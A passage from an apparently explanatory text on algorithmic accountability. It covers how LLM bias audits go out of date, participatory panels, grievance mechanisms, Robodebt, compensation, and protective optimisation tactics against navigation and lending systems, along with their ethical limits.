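Even an honestly conducted test describes a system only on the day it is run. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how quickly test results go out of date for language models that companies rent from a provider. The models read a pitch from a start-up and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in name, which suggested their gender and origin, and in the university they had attended. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later, collecting 248,400 answers in total.

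A year after first testing four models, Facchini could repeat the test on only one. The providers had retired two, and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had the same name, but its answers to identical prompts had changed.

| Effect on the amount GPT-4.1 invested, in standard deviations | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite university instead of a less prestigious one | +0.47 | +0.37 |
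| French name instead of a white American one | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| University in China instead of the United States | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| University in Britain instead of the United States | −0.14 | −0.03 |

Taken together, the changes in the nine effects Facchini measured are unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.005), but no single change passed the strictest test, which accounts for the small number of names in the experiment. Facchini also couldn't tell whether OpenAI had altered the model or only how it ran.

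All the models favoured graduates of elite universities, including the models that replaced discontinued ones, but in different ways. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its replacement funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked the new model for the old model's bias would look mainly at the amounts and miss most of the bias.

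A general warning that these models prefer elite graduates would therefore have stayed accurate for the year, but the measurements would not. This matters in New York City, where employers can rely on a bias audit of their hiring software for up to a year. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, in documents that the providers could edit. The study covers one task and a handful of models, and preferring elite graduates isn't necessarily unfair, so it doesn't establish how long audits in general stay valid. But it is a good reason to repeat audits when the system changes, as well as on a fixed schedule.

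Facchini recommends that providers record the exact version of the model with every answer and announce changes in advance. Albiston and colleagues mention a related idea from medical device regulation, in which the manufacturer agrees in advance to a plan specifying which modifications need a new certificate. A navigation company could agree with a city that any change to the target or to the penalty for side streets needs a new audit, but a new map font does not.

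### Helping to choose the target

Inspection comes after someone has chosen the target. Affected people can have more influence if they help choose it, and some of the choices need their input. The navigation company can count the cars on a street, but it can't measure whether each car is as bad for residents as two lost minutes are for drivers. That is a judgement about whose interests matter and how much, and the company is badly placed to make it alone.

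In a project published in 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that sends surplus food to organisations that feed people. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipients compared pairs of possible destinations for a donation, and the researchers turned each participant's choices into a model of that person's priorities. The models ranked the destinations for each new donation, and the software combined the rankings like votes. The researchers reported a fairer distribution of food than before, and the exercise also revealed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions.

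Voting is riskier when one group is much larger than the other. If 1,000 drivers and 200 households each had one vote on the penalty for side streets, the drivers could set it at zero. A panel with equal numbers of drivers and residents would avoid this, though someone has to decide which streets the residents come from. The company should pay people for their time, or it will hear mainly from those who have an afternoon free. Because it could otherwise consult the panel and ignore it, the company should also promise to follow the panel's decision or publish its reasons for not doing so.

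### Complaints from people who are not customers

No panel will foresee everything, so people also need somewhere to complain. The Digital Services Act is weakest for bystanders in this respect. Anyone can report illegal content to a platform, but only users and the groups that represent them can complain to a regulator about a breach of the Act or claim compensation for one. A teacher who has never used TikTok, for example, can't complain to a regulator herself about its effect on her classroom.

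The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set a broader standard. They call on companies to provide or take part in a grievance mechanism (a process for complaints and remedies) open to anyone their business may harm. They also list eight criteria for judging whether such a process is effective.

| Criterion | What the navigation company could do |
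|---|---|
| Legitimate | Have someone outside the routing team decide complaints |
| Accessible | Accept complaints by telephone, without an account, in the languages that residents speak |
| Predictable | Publish the stages of the process and answer within ten days |
| Equitable | Give residents the traffic data for their street and pay for independent advice |
| Transparent | Tell residents how their case is progressing, and publish the overall results |
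| Rights-compatible | Check that the outcome respects people's rights, and leave them free to go to court |
| A source of continuous learning | Look for the same fault on other streets |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | Design the process with residents, and use an independent third party if talks fail |

The Principles are not binding, and most of the criteria concern procedure, so a company could answer every call politely within ten days and never move a car. The criterion about learning protects best against this, because it covers whether complaints change anything beyond the individual case.

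Australia's Robodebt scheme failed that test badly. From 2015 to 2019, the government looked for overpaid benefits by spreading people's yearly income evenly across fortnights. This average was a convenient proxy for their fortnightly earnings, but it was wrong for anyone with irregular work. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in several cases that the method could not prove a debt. The government didn't challenge his rulings, but it applied them only to the people who had appealed and kept using the method on everyone else for more than two years. In 2020 it agreed to refund about 721 million Australian dollars.

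### Correction and compensation

Repair therefore starts with the cause. The navigation company should first reduce the traffic on the street where residents complained, then look for other streets with the same problem. The hospital software company should find the patients its software ranked too low, because most of them don't know that software ranked them, so they will never complain.

Some harm will remain, and a company can pay for it without waiting for a court to order damages. Suppose the company keeps sending 200 cars down the side street each morning, which harms residents by the equivalent of 400 minutes. At 25 cents a minute, that is $100 a morning, or $25,000 over 250 working days. Each of 200 households would receive $125 a year, and processing individual claims could cost more than that. The company could instead give the street $25,000 a year and let residents decide whether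 to spend it on a crossing guard, windows that block more noise, or trees.

This works for noise and delay, but it would be wrong for danger to children, because nobody should have to accept a higher risk of a child's death in exchange for trees. Money also can't give the pregnant woman her parents' company at the birth. She needed a quick way to reach an official who could speed up the case.

### Countering a system from outside

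People whom a company ignores sometimes find ways to change how its system behaves without its cooperation. Residents have reported false crashes and road closures to Waze so that it sends drivers elsewhere. Uber drivers have switched off their apps together, waited for the apparent shortage of cars to push up fares, and switched them on again. Overdorf and colleagues call such methods protective optimisation technologies and propose designing them systematically. They define these technologies as tools that affected people use to change a system's inputs so that its own optimisation does less harm.

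They write the design problem in two levels. Affected people choose new inputs *x*′ to keep the first quantity low and the second high:

*C*(*x* → *x*′) and *B*(θ\*), where θ\* is the setting that maximises *U*(*x*′, θ)

The company's target is *U*, and θ stands for the settings it controls. The input the system would otherwise have received is *x*, the cost of changing it is *C*, and the benefit to the affected people is *B*. The company will go on maximising *U*, so those people look for inputs that make its best answer tolerable for them.

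The first of Overdorf and colleagues' two case studies concerns towns beside busy highways. Leonia, New Jersey, had tried closing its streets to outsiders, which turned out to be illegal. The researchers instead calculated which roads a town should slow down with speed bumps, stop signs or lower limits. They assumed that Waze sends drivers through the town whenever that is faster. Treating the town as a network, they looked for the shortest total length of road to alter so that no route through it was quicker than staying on the highway.

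| Town | Extra time the town can add to each road | Highway speed below which the app uses the town |
|---|---|---|
| Leonia, New Jersey | None | 31 mph |
| Leonia | 25% | 26 mph |
| Leonia | 75% | 19 mph |
| Lieusaint, France | None | 16 mph |
| Lieusaint | 75% | 10 mph |

The changes would keep cars out of Leonia on all but the worst mornings, but residents' trips would also take longer, especially in Lieusaint. If traffic on the highway stopped completely, driving through town would be faster whatever changes the town made. These results come from maps and estimated speeds, and no town has tested the plan.

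The second study concerns a bank that uses software to predict who will repay a loan. Overdorf and colleagues wanted to help people with little money in their accounts whom the software wrongly rejects. They propose that volunteers with similar profiles take out loans and repay them. Once the bank retrains the software on the new records, it should become more willing to lend to such people. They simulated this with 1,000 real German loan records, using 800 to train the software. Ten well-chosen loans reduced wrong rejections in the target group by nine, or by seven when other customers were also borrowing.

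The software also approved more people who would not repay, and these approvals rose sharply from the seventh extra loan. Such loans lose the bank money and may leave the borrowers worse off than a refusal would have. Overdorf and colleagues admit that it isn't clear whether any technical fix can make such a lending system fair.

### Objections to fighting back

Companies may complain that these methods game their systems. Overdorf and colleagues reply that the methods are meant for people with no better defence, and that they can expose a harm the company would rather hide. This reply is stronger for some methods than for others. A speed bump really does slow cars, so a town that builds one gives the app accurate information about a street it has the authority to change. Berkeley's giant flowerpots worked in the same way. A false crash report, however, misleads every driver who relies on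 it, possibly including one on the way to hospital. Such a report might be excusable if a child were in danger and nobody would listen, but false reports are a bad basis for a traffic policy.

Access is also unequal. The credit plan needs volunteers who can afford to borrow, someone who understands machine learning, and data similar to the bank's. A prosperous suburb is more likely to have all of these than the people the bank turns away. Overdorf and colleagues warn that if several groups use such tools against one another, those with the most knowledge and money will probably win. Public funding for technical help would reduce this advantage, as legal aid does in court, but not remove it.

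The cars that avoid Leonia may harm others by moving to the next town. Suppose 200 cars leave a street where each does harm worth 2 minutes and take a street past a school, where each does harm worth 3. The first street is spared 400 minutes of harm, but the second suffers 600. The plan for Leonia would still count as a complete success, because its measure of benefit is whether the app sends any cars through Leonia. The town has chosen a target that is easy to compute but omits the harm to its neighbours.
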